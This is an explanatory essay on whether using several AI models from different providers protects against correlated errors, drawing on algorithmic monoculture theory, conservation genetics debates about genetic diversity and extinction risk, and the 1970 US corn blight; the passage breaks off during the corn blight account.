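# Does diversity among deployed AI models protect against correlated failure?

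## What it means for AI models to differ and to fail together

Organisations that rely on AI models often use several. One language model (a program trained on a large body of text to generate text) may write software that another reviews, or five models may answer the same question and the majority answer is used. Cost and capability explain some of this, but another reason is safety, since one model may get right what another gets wrong. That benefit depends on the models failing in different cases. Similarly, many conservation biologists expect a species with more genetic variety to be safer from extinction, but they disagree about which variety matters.

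Suppose a hospital uses one company's model to draft prescriptions and another company's model to check them by working out each dose itself. In this invented example, each model gets the dose wrong for 5% of patients, or 500 out of 10,000. If the models fail independently, the checking model is also wrong for 5% of the 500 patients whose doses the drafting model got wrong, so both are wrong for 25 patients. But if both models learned from the same outdated dosing table, the checking model might be wrong for 400 of those 500. Each model would still be wrong for 500 patients in total, so neither would be less accurate, but the number of patients for whom both are wrong would be 16 times higher.

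Correlated failure means that several models fail on the same inputs more often than their separate failure rates would predict. A shared wrong answer is narrower and means that two or more models give the same incorrect answer to the same question. Shared wrong answers are worse when models are used to check each other, because if two models give different wrong doses, the disagreement can send the prescription to a pharmacist. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore separates the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, from the chance that they agree, given that both are wrong. In the hospital with the outdated table, at least one model errs for 600 patients, and both err for 400 of them. If the wrong doses match in three-quarters of those 400 cases, comparing the models' answers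 misses the error for 300 patients, half of the original 600.

### Four ways for two models to differ

Two models can differ in name, in descent, in what their answers mean, and in which inputs they fail on. People who call a set of models diverse may mean any of these.

Nominal diversity is the number of providers, model families or architectures (the internal designs of the networks) in use. It is the easiest kind of diversity to check, since a hospital administrator can find most of this information on invoices, but it gives the weakest assurance against correlated failure. An extra reviewer that repeats the others' errors adds what Tieman and Markou call "nominal redundancy", and surveys have found that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than would be expected from their error rates.

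Descent is harder to see, because two products with different names may derive from the same earlier model. Lineage distance is an estimate of how distantly two models are related by descent. What related models have in common depends on how developers make them. In pretraining, a developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in a very large corpus and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. The resulting base model contains most of the finished product's knowledge, including whatever was out of date in the corpus. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers and behaves by training it further on sample answers, ratings of its responses, and tasks whose results a program can check. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. This is a cheap way to pass on the teacher's abilities,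 but it may also pass on its mistakes. Two companies that have never worked together can therefore end up with related faults because they used the same web pages, the same purchased ratings, or the same teacher.

Models can also share a fault because something is missing from their training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) compares several models trained on one dataset with several models that each have an independent dataset. With independent datasets, if a single training run gets a given case wrong with probability *q*, then all *k* models get it wrong with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>, which is one in a thousand for three models and a *q* of one in ten. A shared dataset gives no such guarantee. If a rare group makes up a fraction *p* of the population, the chance that a dataset of *n* randomly drawn records leaves it out entirely is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.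 For a group of one in a thousand and a dataset of a thousand records, that chance is about 37 percent, and every model trained on those records may then fail the same people, however many models there are. With about 4,600 records, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Where an error comes instead from the luck of the training run, such as its random starting point, Cohen and colleagues show that training again on the same data can be enough to avoid a shared failure. Their theorems concern yes-or-no classifiers, such as a program that accepts or rejects loan applicants, and a web-scale corpus is not a random sample, but models trained on the same corpus still share its gaps.

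Models can also differ in what their outputs mean. To measure this, researchers give two models the same prompts, convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the distance between the lists. But a difference across ordinary answers may not extend to the answers that matter. Two models may give different advice on living with a new diagnosis, one practical and the other consoling, and both may overlook the same drug interaction. Tieman and Markou add that models can arrive at similar answers by different processes and at dissimilar answers by the same one. They try to infer the process with their own measure, inferred generative-process (IGP) diversity, which is based on how much better a file compressor works on two models' responses together than on each alone.

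The hospital needs two models that fail on different inputs. Two models from one company may do so if they make mistakes on different drugs, while choosing models from rival companies doesn't guarantee it. This kind of difference also takes the most work to establish, because someone has to know the right doses and test both models on prescriptions like the ones that will actually come up.

### Neutral variation, functional variation and spare parts

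Geneticists make a similar distinction between neutral genetic diversity, which has no effect on survival or reproduction, and functional diversity, which does. Biologists commonly estimate a wild population's diversity from neutral stretches of DNA, although, as *Loss of Mhc and Neutral Variation in Peary Caribou* points out, functional genes confer fitness. Mhc genes, for example, confer resistance to disease. A count of neutral variants can mislead about the diversity of such genes because only chance changes the frequency of neutral variants from one generation to the next, whereas both chance and natural selection act on functional genes.

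The difference between neutral and adaptive variation matters most when conditions change. A population that cannot move away or adjust its behaviour or growth has to adapt, and Kirk and Freeland (2011) argue in *Applications and Implications of Neutral versus Non-neutral Markers in Molecular Ecology* that it can do so only through adaptive variation, the kind selection can act on. Teixeira and Huber (2020) go further in *Dismantling a dogma* and deny that neutral diversity has any simple general relationship with extinction risk. However, neutrality can depend on the environment. Mergeay (2024) writes of "conditionally neutral" variants in *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*, and a variant that has no effect in today's climate might matter in a warmer one.

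Ecologists also use the term functional diversity, but for variety in the roles that species play, such as grazing or pollinating. *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience* (Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues, 2003) introduced a separate term, response diversity, for the variety of reactions to environmental change among species that contribute to the same ecosystem function. *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability* (Kunze, Petchey and colleagues, 2025) explains the contrast through traits. How fast a species can take up resources affects the work it does in the ecosystem, while its heat tolerance affects whether it will still be doing that work after a hot summer.

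Coral reefs illustrate the distinction. Small territorial fish, sea urchins and schools of larger, wider-ranging fish all keep the algae down. *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy*, by Walker, Crépin and colleagues, describes how the roaming fish go on grazing after a local storm kills the grazers that cannot get away. Ten species of grazer would provide no reserve if the same storm killed them all. The same is true of any backup. A hospital's generator has to do the same job as the mains supply and keep running through the event that cuts the mains. If it stands in a basement that floods in the same storm, it will fail when the hospital needs it.

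Walker and colleagues call this "false response diversity". Their example is a fishing community whose members take up selling and repairing fishing gear as a second livelihood, which is of little use if the fish disappear. They also describe how, before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, each bank had diversified its holdings, but many used similar models to manage risk, so the sector had come to respond in the same way. Hospitals could repeat that pattern if each spreads its work over several AI models but they all pick the same ones.

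Response diversity does not always help. Using simulations and data from 134 experiments, Kunze and colleagues studied sudden, temporary shocks, which harm most species at once. The species' average response determined how stable the community was, and variation in their responses was related to stability only where the species did not interact. This is a reason to be wary of replacing a good checker model with a worse one merely because the worse one differs more from the other models.

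From here on, functional diversity means variation that changes the outcome we care about, which is survival for a population and success or failure for a set of models. For models that do the same job, this is close to what ecologists call response diversity. A hospital that uses one model to transcribe and another to translate has functional diversity in the ecologists' sense, but it has no backup for either model.

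### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, is at the low end of the scale. The term comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a crop of identical plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that algorithmic monoculture can also do harm without any such disaster, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than whatever it replaced.

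In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms go in random order, and each hires the highest candidate still available on its ranking. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, or it can use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. Welfare is the total quality of the people hired. If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second. If its own staff had ranked the candidates instead, it would have had another chance to spot a strong candidate whom the algorithm ranked too low.

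The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on each ranking must be better on average than the second candidate on that ranking. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival used a less accurate ranking, since such a rival leaves better candidates behind. Let U<sub>H</sub> be the expected quality of a firm's hire when it goes first and uses its own staff. Let U<sub>AH</sub> and U<sub>HH</sub> be the expected quality of its hire when it goes second and uses its own staff, after a rival that used the algorithm (U<sub>AH</sub>) or the rival's own staff (U<sub>HH</sub>).

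If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as the firms' own staff, a firm whose rival uses it will prefer its staff, because their ranking is independent of the rival's. As the algorithm's accuracy rises, it reaches a point where that firm does equally well with either. At that point, total welfare is U<sub>H</sub> + U<sub>AH</sub> if both firms use the algorithm and U<sub>H</sub> + U<sub>HH</sub> if both use their own staff. The second total is larger because a firm does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm does best to adopt it whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither adopted it.

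In one example with three candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan put the loss from sharing an algorithm at about 4 percent. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm ends up with 0.551 instead of 0.552. They can also construct cases in which total welfare turns negative because the firms hire people who cost more than they produce. But sharing is harmless under the Plackett–Luce model, a standard way of modelling noisy rankings, and a nearly perfect algorithm is worth sharing in any case. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem therefore shows that when each user picks the most accurate model available, the users together may not make the best decisions, though the loss is often small.

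### Two answers

One view is that using different models is largely enough to protect against correlated failure. Companies make different choices about data, network design and post-training, and as long as their models' mistakes do not overlap completely, a second model will catch some of the first one's errors. A second provider also covers for an outage or a faulty update at the first. Nobody can list in advance all the inputs on which models will fail, so broad variety may be the best hedge available, much as a genetic variant that is neutral in one environment may become useful in another. This kind of diversity is also easy to measure by counting providers.

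The rival answer is that only functional diversity protects, and that models' names and lineages are at best a rough guide to it. On this view, relying on the number of providers can do harm. A hospital that uses models from two companies, and therefore stops asking a pharmacist to check prescriptions, may be worse off than one that knows it has a single model and keeps the pharmacist. The first hospital should run both models on the same difficult prescriptions and see where each fails. But a test covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to include, so two models that fail on different questions in the test may still fail together on something new.

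Evidence can settle part of this disagreement. If using different models is enough to protect against correlated failure, sets of models from more providers or more distant lineages should fail together markedly less often than equally accurate sets with less variety. Otherwise, the number of providers and the distance between lineages should predict little about joint failure, and measures closer to the models' actual behaviour should predict more.

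## Comparisons and simulations of genetic diversity and extinction risk

Conservation geneticists face a problem similar to that of a hospital choosing its AI models. They can easily measure how much a species' DNA varies, but they can rarely tell which variation affects its survival. In a 2021 paper, Teixeira and Huber started a dispute about how useful this measurement is. They reasoned that if genetic diversity strongly affects survival in the wild, endangered species should on average have less of it than safe ones.

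To check, they plotted published estimates of heterozygosity in mammals against the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Heterozygosity is the share of positions in an animal's genome where the copies inherited from its two parents differ. Biologists usually treat genome-wide heterozygosity as a measure of neutral genetic diversity. The Red List sorts species by extinction risk, from Least Concern through Near Threatened, Vulnerable and Endangered to Critically Endangered.

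The categories overlapped heavily. The Sumatran orangutan is critically endangered because of deforestation, yet its neutral diversity is almost twice that of humans. The baiji, or Yangtze river dolphin, is critically endangered and has extremely low heterozygosity, as the usual view would predict, but it lost its variation in a population collapse around 20,000 years ago, during the last ice age. Koalas show the opposite of the expected pattern within a single species. Those in southern Australia have very little diversity and are so numerous that some have starved, while the more diverse koalas of New South Wales and Queensland are under severe threat.

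Teixeira and Huber added that some endangered species will have low diversity because small populations lose variation, whether or not the loss harms them. A correlation across species between low diversity and extinction risk would therefore not show that low diversity causes the risk. The absence of a correlation is also hard to interpret, because variation takes time to disappear.

### How a small population loses variation

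Parents pass on a random sample of their gene copies. Some copies leave no descendants, so over generations the remaining copies trace back to fewer and fewer ancestors. Geneticists call this process drift, and it is faster in small populations. They express its speed as effective population size (Ne), the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one. Ne is usually well below the headcount, partly because a few animals may produce most of the young.

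An idealised population of Ne individuals holds 2Ne copies of each gene. If we draw two copies from the next generation, the chance that both descend from the same parental copy is 1/(2Ne). Two such copies are identical unless one has mutated, so heterozygosity falls by the fraction 1/(2Ne) each generation. Starting from H<sub>0</sub>, the heterozygosity left after *t* generations is

H<sub>t</sub> = H<sub>0</sub> × (1 − 1/(2Ne))<sup>*t*</sup>

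The formula ignores new mutations and immigrants, both of which add variation. It gives the following shares of the original heterozygosity:

| Ne | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 97.5% | 95% |

Even at an Ne of 25, which is dangerously low for a wild species, the loss is only 2% a generation. About 82% of the variation remains after 10 generations and 36% after 50, so a collapsed population can still look diverse, for centuries if the animals breed slowly. *Genomic Diversity as a Key Conservation Criterion* (Jeon, Black and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula over a fixed 100 years, which is 50 generations for an antelope that reproduces at two years old and five for a whale with 20-year generations. If both fell to an Ne of 25, the antelope would have 36%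 of its heterozygosity after a century and the whale 90%, so genetic samples from the whale would still mostly reflect the population before the collapse.

Someone who looks only at genetic diversity can miss a population's collapse. A seahorse population in the Ria Formosa, a lagoon in Portugal, fell drastically between 2001 and 2008, but *The paradox of retained genetic diversity of Hippocampus guttulatus* reports more genetic diversity in 2013 than in 2001. The two samples differed in size, which may have distorted the comparison. One sign of trouble was that the seahorses had become more closely related to one another.

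The lag matters more with the Red List, because a species can reach a high threat category long before its genome changes much. Assessors look at declines over ten years or three generations, and a species that loses half its habitat in that time can count as endangered. Three generations at an effective population size of 25 remove only 6% of heterozygosity.

### How the loss does harm

Losing neutral variants does no harm in itself, but drift and inbreeding act on the rest of the genome at the same time.

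Most animals carry some harmful gene variants that are wholly or partly recessive, so one normal copy hides most of their effect. In a small population, mates are more often related, and their young more often inherit the same harmful variant from both parents. The resulting drop in survival and fertility is called inbreeding depression. Average inbreeding rises by 1/(2Ne) a generation, the same rate at which heterozygosity falls. This shared rate is the main theoretical reason for using neutral diversity as a warning sign.

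Inbreeding also exposes harmful variants to natural selection. When an animal with two copies of a lethal variant dies young, both copies disappear with it, and the variant becomes rarer. This is called purging, and some biologists have hoped that it protects populations that stay small for a long time. It works best on variants that are very harmful and strongly recessive. *Conservation genetics as a management tool* (Willi, Kristensen and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 119 zoo populations in which only 12% showed significant purging.

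Purging leaves most mildly harmful variants in place. In a small population, chance outweighs weak selection, so some of these variants spread until every animal has two copies. Geneticists call the resulting loss of fitness drift load. It is easy to overlook because inbreeding can't worsen a fault that every animal already has, so a population may show little inbreeding depression and still be in poor health. Kardos, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) give an example from ibex, a group of wild goats, in *The crucial role of genome-wide genetic variation in conservation*. Alpine ibex once fell to about 100 animals, while Iberian ibex fell only to about 1,000. The Alpine species now has fewer highly harmful variants than the Iberian one but more mildly harmful ones, as expected if purging removed the highly harmful variants and drift spread the mildly harmful ones.

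If drift load lowers the birth rate, the population shrinks, which speeds up drift and lets more harmful variants spread. This feedback loop is called mutational meltdown, and it can end in extinction.

A small population may also lose the genetic variation that gives it adaptive potential, the ability to evolve when conditions change. For a given trait, biologists measure this variation as additive genetic variance. In theory, it should fall along with neutral diversity, and in most laboratory experiments it does. The evidence from the wild is weaker. Willi and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis of natural populations in which heritability, the additive share of a trait's total variation, did not tend to be higher in larger populations. Kardos and colleagues attribute such results to small samples, too few traits and a shortage of data on declining species, in which the link should be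 strongest. They also note that a population collapse can briefly increase additive variance, because drift changes how the effects of genes combine. These are reasonable explanations for a weak correlation, but there is still less direct evidence for the loss of adaptive potential than for inbreeding depression.

### Two sets of simulations

Teixeira and Huber accept that harmful variants can build up over long periods in small populations, but they doubt whether neutral diversity indicates when the build-up has become dangerous. They simulated populations of constant size, from 200 to 25,000 individuals, for 100,000 generations. Each genome had 1,000 exons, the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and about two-thirds of the mutations in them were harmful. Neutral diversity rose in proportion to population size, but mean fitness was close to its maximum in every population above about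 5,000 and dropped severely only below about 1,000.

In such a world, a species of 25,000 has five times the neutral diversity of a species of 5,000 but almost no advantage in fitness. This is a good argument against ranking large, healthy populations by their diversity. It is less reassuring about small populations, because those under 1,000 suffered in Teixeira and Huber's simulation.

They also simulated how two populations adapted to a change in environment. One had 1,000 members before the change and the other had 100, and both had 100 afterwards. Variants that had lowered fitness by a tenth now raised it by a tenth. At the moment of change, the historically larger population had ten times as much neutral diversity. Yet over 500 runs, similar numbers of the newly useful variants spread through the two populations. The historically smaller population had fewer of these variants, but each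 was more common because selection had been less effective at keeping it rare. This made each variant less likely to disappear by chance.

The result depends on the useful variants having been harmful before the change. Teixeira and Huber cite experiments suggesting that this is typical. If the variants had been neutral, the larger population would have held more of them, and neutral diversity would have been a fair guide to adaptive potential.

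Kardos and colleagues simulated populations with more frequent and more damaging mutations, holding each population at one of nine effective sizes, from 10 to 1,000, for 1,000 generations. The smaller populations ended up with less genome-wide diversity, less additive variance and a higher drift load, but fewer hidden recessive variants. Across this range of sizes, lower diversity was associated with lower fitness.

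They then cut populations from an Ne of 1,000 to 25. Over the next 100 generations, diversity fell and drift load rose. The load could become quite high before diversity had fallen by much, so a manager who waits for a clear drop in diversity may act too late. When five immigrants arrived every two generations for the first 50 generations, diversity stayed high and the load stayed low.

In another set of simulations, Kardos and colleagues tracked the number of animals when a habitat's capacity was cut from 1,000 or 500 animals to 100 for 2, 10 or 50 generations. Extinction rates were very high when the reduction lasted 50 generations. After a brief reduction, populations that had always been small could do better than historically large ones, because the small populations had already lost many of their hidden harmful variants.

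A more diverse population can be more fragile than a less diverse one. A simulation by Kyriazis and colleagues, which Teixeira and Huber cite, led to a related warning about genetic rescue, in which managers bring in outside animals to restore variation. Animals from a very diverse population can also bring many harmful recessive variants, and in the simulation a source population of intermediate diversity gave the best results.

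The two teams disagree largely because they chose different mutation rates. Kardos and colleagues calculated the number of new harmful mutations per individual per generation in Teixeira and Huber's model. Each individual has two copies of 1,000 exons, each exon mutates with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and about 66% of the mutations are harmful:

2 × 1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.66 ≈ 0.013

The best estimate for fruit flies is 1.2, about 92 times higher, and an estimate for hominids (humans and the other great apes) is 1.6. The difference could easily turn a negligible loss of fitness into a serious one. If harmful effects multiply, a 1% loss repeated 92 times leaves about 40% of the original fitness.

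Teixeira and Huber also left out mutations with very large effects, such as lethal ones. Kardos and colleagues found that this affected the amount of inbreeding depression, which geneticists measure in lethal equivalents. One lethal equivalent is a set of variants that would cause one death on average if an animal had two copies of each. Models from three papers that played down the importance of genetic diversity, including Teixeira and Huber's, produced between less than 0.05 and about 1 lethal equivalent. By comparison, the median for juvenile survival alone in captive mammals is 3.1, and an estimate for total fitness in wild mammals is 12.

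This badly weakens Teixeira and Huber's claim that harmful mutations matter little above a modest population size. It is a weaker objection to the model of Kyriazis and colleagues, which used a mutation rate only 2.6 times lower than the fruit-fly estimate. Kardos and colleagues also admit that the true rates are very uncertain for most wild species.

Even with a correct mutation rate, we couldn't predict how many animals would die out, because lower fitness doesn't always mean fewer animals. Suppose harmful variants make some deer worse at finding food in a valley that can feed 200. Fitter deer eat what the weaker ones miss, so the valley still holds 200. Biologists call it soft selection when an individual's success depends on how it compares with its neighbours. If the variants instead made deer infertile regardless of their neighbours, the herd might shrink. Teixeira and Huber use models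 of soft selection to argue that mutation load can leave population size unchanged. Kardos and colleagues agree that soft selection may explain why some inbred populations persist, but nobody knows how common it is.

### The populations that nobody can count

Several animals seem to do well with almost no genetic variation. Teixeira and Huber name the San Nicolas Island fox, the vaquita (a small porpoise) and the brown hyena. Biologists had observed no loss of fitness or obvious genetic disease in any of them. Teixeira and Huber also cite fruit-fly populations that lived for many generations with only 25 members and showed no loss of fitness compared with outbred wild flies.

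Kardos and colleagues reply that biologists can study only the populations that survived, an argument the conservation biologist Michael Soulé made in the 1980s under the name "fallacy of the accident". If 100 island populations crash to a handful of animals and 90 of them die out, a visitor a few centuries later will find only the ten survivors, all apparently healthy despite having little diversity, and wrongly conclude that low diversity is safe. The same bias affects some of Teixeira and Huber's evidence on adaptation. Steelhead trout from California, which normally spend part of their lives in the ocean, adapted to Lake Michigan after people released them there in the 1880s, despite a severe bottleneck. But researchers can't sequence fish from introductions that failed, because none survive.

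Surviving populations alone cannot show how dangerous low diversity is, so biologists have to follow populations from the start and count those that die out too. Kardos and colleagues cite several studies that do this. Inbred laboratory lines usually die out faster than control lines, and local populations of the Glanville fritillary butterfly were more likely to go extinct if they had less genetic variation. Ancient DNA can also recover some of the missing cases. The Molecular Ecologist's *How do you use genome wide diversity in conservation* (2021) describes a review of extinct animals, including mammoths, passenger pigeons and cave bears, that found no consistent genetic pattern. Diversity may fall suddenly or gradually before an extinction, or it may have been low for a very long time.

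Genetic rescue provides more direct evidence, because it changes the genetic variation in a population while adding only a few animals. Willi and colleagues describe the mountain pygmy-possums of Mount Buller in Australia, which had lost over 80% of their genetic diversity and had an effective population size (Ne) close to 10. Managers rebuilt the habitat and controlled predators, but the population did not recover. In 2011 they brought in six males from another mountain, and the population grew rapidly. They added six more males from a third population in 2014, and by 2019 Mount Buller had more possums than ever recorded there before. There was no untreated population for comparison, and the earlier habitat work may have had a delayed effect, but six males are too few for their numbers alone to explain the growth.

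The best-known counterexample is the wolves of Isle Royale, in Lake Superior. A single male arrived from the mainland, and the population benefited at first. He then fathered so many pups that within two generations the wolves were highly inbred again, and their numbers collapsed. Critics of genetic rescue have treated this as a warning that new variation can do harm. Kardos and colleagues consider it a poor guide to planned rescues, which usually involve several animals and, they say, nearly always increase population growth.

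### Managing selected genes

If neutral diversity is an uncertain guide, managers could directly protect the variation that matters. Teixeira and Huber recommend attending to specific functional genes, such as the disease-resistance genes of the major histocompatibility complex (MHC). Natural selection can keep several versions of such genes in a population even after a severe bottleneck. They also cite Australian cane toads, in which diversity in genes for resisting heat and dehydration was related only weakly or not at all to effective population size.

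Kardos and colleagues object that biologists seldom know enough to choose the right genes. Most traits depend on many genes with small effects, and a gene's effect can change with the environment and with the rest of the genome. The MHC is one of the best-studied regions of the human genome, but its organisation is poorly understood in most other vertebrates. Some MHC variants are harmful, and others seem to help only in certain environments. Preserving every rare variant could therefore preserve some that make animals ill.

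Selecting for a few genes can also speed up the loss of variation in the rest of the genome. Suppose a zoo has 50 breeding animals and only 10 carry a prized MHC variant. If the zoo breeds from those 10 alone, and we treat the number of breeders as Ne, the loss of heterozygosity rises from 1% to 5% a generation. After 10 generations, the population would have 60% of its original heterozygosity instead of 90%. The zoo would have protected animals against one known disease but lost variation that might matter in the next epidemic. Kardos and colleagues don't rule out managing particular genes, but they want managers to weigh the gain against the loss of variation elsewhere in the genome.

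The strongest argument for using neutral diversity as a practical guide requires only that neutral variants decline along with useful variants that nobody has identified. DeWoody, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *The long-standing significance of genetic diversity in conservation*, argue that the two usually decline together in small populations, because drift there overwhelms selection. They cite a study of yellow warblers and lodgepole pines in which ranking populations by genome-wide diversity gave the same order as ranking them by adaptive diversity. The cane toads are evidence against this link, so how well one kind of diversity indicates the other seems to depend on the species and the genes.

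DeWoody and colleagues also list more than 50 examples in which animals or plants with more genetic diversity survived better, reproduced more or were healthier. For example, among threatened desert tortoises that managers moved to new sites, the 79 that survived had significantly higher heterozygosity than the 87 that died. The list does not show how often such a link occurs, because DeWoody and colleagues chose examples with positive results and did not search the literature systematically. Teixeira and Huber cite reviews in which heterozygosity explained, on average, only about 1% of the differences in fitness among individuals.

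Both findings can be true. If every animal in a population is about equally inbred, heterozygosity will be a poor predictor of which ones breed successfully, even if inbreeding has made them all less successful. The 1% figure is a good reason not to judge an individual by its heterozygosity, but it does not measure how much breeding success a whole population loses to inbreeding.

García-Dorado and Caballero (2021), in *Neutral genetic diversity as a useful tool for conservation biology*, also replied to Teixeira and Huber. Mergeay thinks the replies, including theirs, effectively countered the original argument, since greater genome-wide diversity goes with more additive variance, a lower drift load and a lower risk of meltdown. That is a fair assessment of whether managers should try to keep diversity, but Teixeira and Huber's argument holds up better on whether diversity can be used to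 identify species in danger.

### Comparisons since the dispute began

Researchers had compared genetic diversity with Red List threat category before 2021, with mixed results. The Molecular Ecologist lists two comparisons that found no significant link, one of 30 species by Díez-del-Molino and colleagues and one of 78 by Brüniche-Olsen and colleagues. The Zoonomia Consortium, a project that compares mammal genomes, found a significant link among 101 species. But threat category and heterozygosity, a measure of genetic diversity, shared only about 6% of their variation, so the link would be of little use for judging any one species.

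Kardos and colleagues give several reasons to expect weak results even if lost diversity is dangerous. Besides the lag, they note that species differ in mutation rate, generation time and long-term population size, all of which affect diversity. Many comparisons represent a species with a single genome, which may come from a captive animal. The Red List is also an imperfect measure of extinction risk, because assessors do not always interpret its guidelines consistently.

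Species at the low-risk end of the list are also less secure genetically than they appear. About 65% of listed species are in the two lowest-risk categories, but *Large future genetic diversity losses are predicted even with habitat protection* reports that about 65% of those are declining. It attributes most of the expected loss of genetic diversity to species like these, which are not classed as threatened. Comparing threatened with non-threatened species therefore partly means comparing two groups that are both losing genetic variation.

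Later studies have dealt with some of these problems. Jeon and colleagues collected genomes from 82 mammal species, with at least two animals from the same wild population for each, and used 72 species in their main tests. They relied mostly on Watterson's theta, which measures diversity by the number of positions in the genome that vary within a sample. They also corrected for ancestry, because related species tend to share traits such as body size and generation time, so ten species of whale are not ten independent pieces of evidence. After the correction, lower theta was still associated with a higher threat of extinction, and one measure of inbreeding was also associated with threat.

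On average, theta was more than twice as high in non-threatened species (0.0034) as in threatened ones (0.0015). But the standard deviation in each group was larger than its mean, and the averages did not fall steadily as the threat increased, with 0.0012 for vulnerable species, 0.0019 for endangered ones and 0.0013 for critically endangered ones. Jeon and colleagues also trained simple programs to sort species into threatened and non-threatened from the genetic measures, and none was right more than 60% of the time. Of the 80 species in the full collection with a threat category, 45 were threatened, so always answering "threatened" would have been right 56% of the time.

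Jeon and colleagues, who include DeWoody, still want genetic diversity to become a Red List criterion. Their proposal relies mainly on Ne and on how much heterozygosity a species would lose over the next 100 years at its present Ne. This is a sensible way to deal with the lag, because Ne can indicate that a population is losing variation while most of it remains. But Ne is hard to estimate, and the proposed criterion has not yet been shown to predict which species die out.

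Sozzoni, Balacco and colleagues (2025), in *Quaternary Habitat Fluctuations and Demographic Dynamics in Turtles*, compared 22 species of tortoises and freshwater turtles and found that neither heterozygosity nor average past Ne was correlated with Red List status. With only 22 species, they could easily have missed a modest link. Heterozygosity should also lag furthest behind population decline in animals like turtles, which mature late and live long. Habitat loss and illegal trade can ruin a turtle population within two or three generations, while its heterozygosity hardly changes.

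In the largest recent comparison, *The Vertebrate Genomes Project Phase I*, Formenti, Absolon and colleagues (2026) analysed 579 species, 24% of them threatened. High-quality genomes let them separate old and recent influences on diversity. When an animal's parents are related, it inherits identical long stretches of DNA from both, called runs of homozygosity. The share of the genome in long runs measures recent inbreeding. Heterozygosity in the rest of the genome depends more on how large the population was in the distant past.

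Before correction for ancestry, threatened species had more of their genome in long runs of homozygosity and less heterozygosity outside them. After the correction, heterozygosity outside the runs was still clearly linked to threat status (p = 0.002), but the inbreeding measure, the share of the genome in long runs, was not (p = 0.054). That p-value is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to conclude that recent inbreeding doesn't matter. Still, heterozygosity outside the runs held up better, and it is less informative about recent events.

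One explanation is that a long history of small populations makes a species vulnerable. Formenti and colleagues found that threatened species tended to have smaller effective populations as far back as 10 million years ago, long before people could have caused their decline. *The contribution of historical processes to contemporary extinction risk in placental mammals*, a study of 240 mammals from the Zoonomia project, found that species with a smaller historical Ne carry proportionally more harmful variants and face a higher risk of extinction. This supports the idea that drift load does lasting damage. But species with historically small populations may also be large, slow to breed or confined to small areas, and any of these traits would put them at risk regardless of their genes. Correcting for ancestry only partly solves this problem.

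Willi and colleagues think genetic diversity should not be used to compare species. Conservation geneticists mostly compare populations of one species, or one population at different times, so that differences in mutation rate and way of life largely cancel out. On this view, the fact that orangutans are more diverse than humans is a poor guide to their safety, but a fall in the diversity of one orangutan population would be a reason to act. Geneticists had watched such a fall in the possums of Mount Buller as their numbers collapsed.

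Across species, then, neutral genetic diversity does not reliably predict extinction risk, but losing diversity may still harm a population.

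## Field evidence from crop epidemics and ecosystems

A crop epidemic is a closer comparison than extinction for several AI models getting the same prescription wrong. In an epidemic, one cause reaches many fields in the same season, and each field's fate depends largely on whether its plants have a particular weakness. A species usually declines over many generations, and the causes differ between species. Researchers can also run experiments on crop disease that they can't run on extinction, by planting varieties side by side and exposing them to the same disease.

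### The 1970 corn blight

Until 1969, southern corn leaf blight was a minor fungal disease in the United States. Most farmers grew hybrid corn, which seed companies produced by crossing inbred lines. To keep the female plants from pollinating themselves, workers once had to pull off their tassels, the male flowers. In the 1960s, companies widely adopted female plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a seed inherits it from its mother. The Texas type contains a gene that prevents the plant from making working pollen, so nobody had to pull the tassels. Other types of cytoplasm did this too, but the Texas type became popular because it was reliable in hot weather, as Shike explains in *When the Corn Died*.

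Each company had a good reason for its choice, but together they put the same cytoplasm into most of the country's corn. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimates the share at 85 to 90% of the corn grown in 1970. That spring, the Illinois plant pathologist Art Hooker warned that the hybrids came from many different inbred lines but that their cytoplasm was "essentially uniform". Most of the crop also relied on only a few of the available inbred lines. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993), using figures from a 1972 National Academy of Sciences report, lists 197 publicly released lines in 1969, but the hybrids on at least 71% of corn land drew on just six.

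As a side effect, the Texas gene made corn very susceptible to race T, a new strain of the blight fungus. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that scientists discovered the strain in the Philippines in 1961 and that it appeared in the Corn Belt in 1969. Plant pathologists in Wisconsin had noticed a similar weakness to another disease, yellow leaf blight. In fields where breeders were crossing corn, the female plants, which had Texas cytoplasm, had severe blight, while the male plants had little. The pathologists then planted two inbreds that differed genetically only in their cytoplasm. *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (UW–Madison Plant Pathology, 2025) reports that the plants with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and the others resistant, a pattern that counting hybrids would not have revealed.

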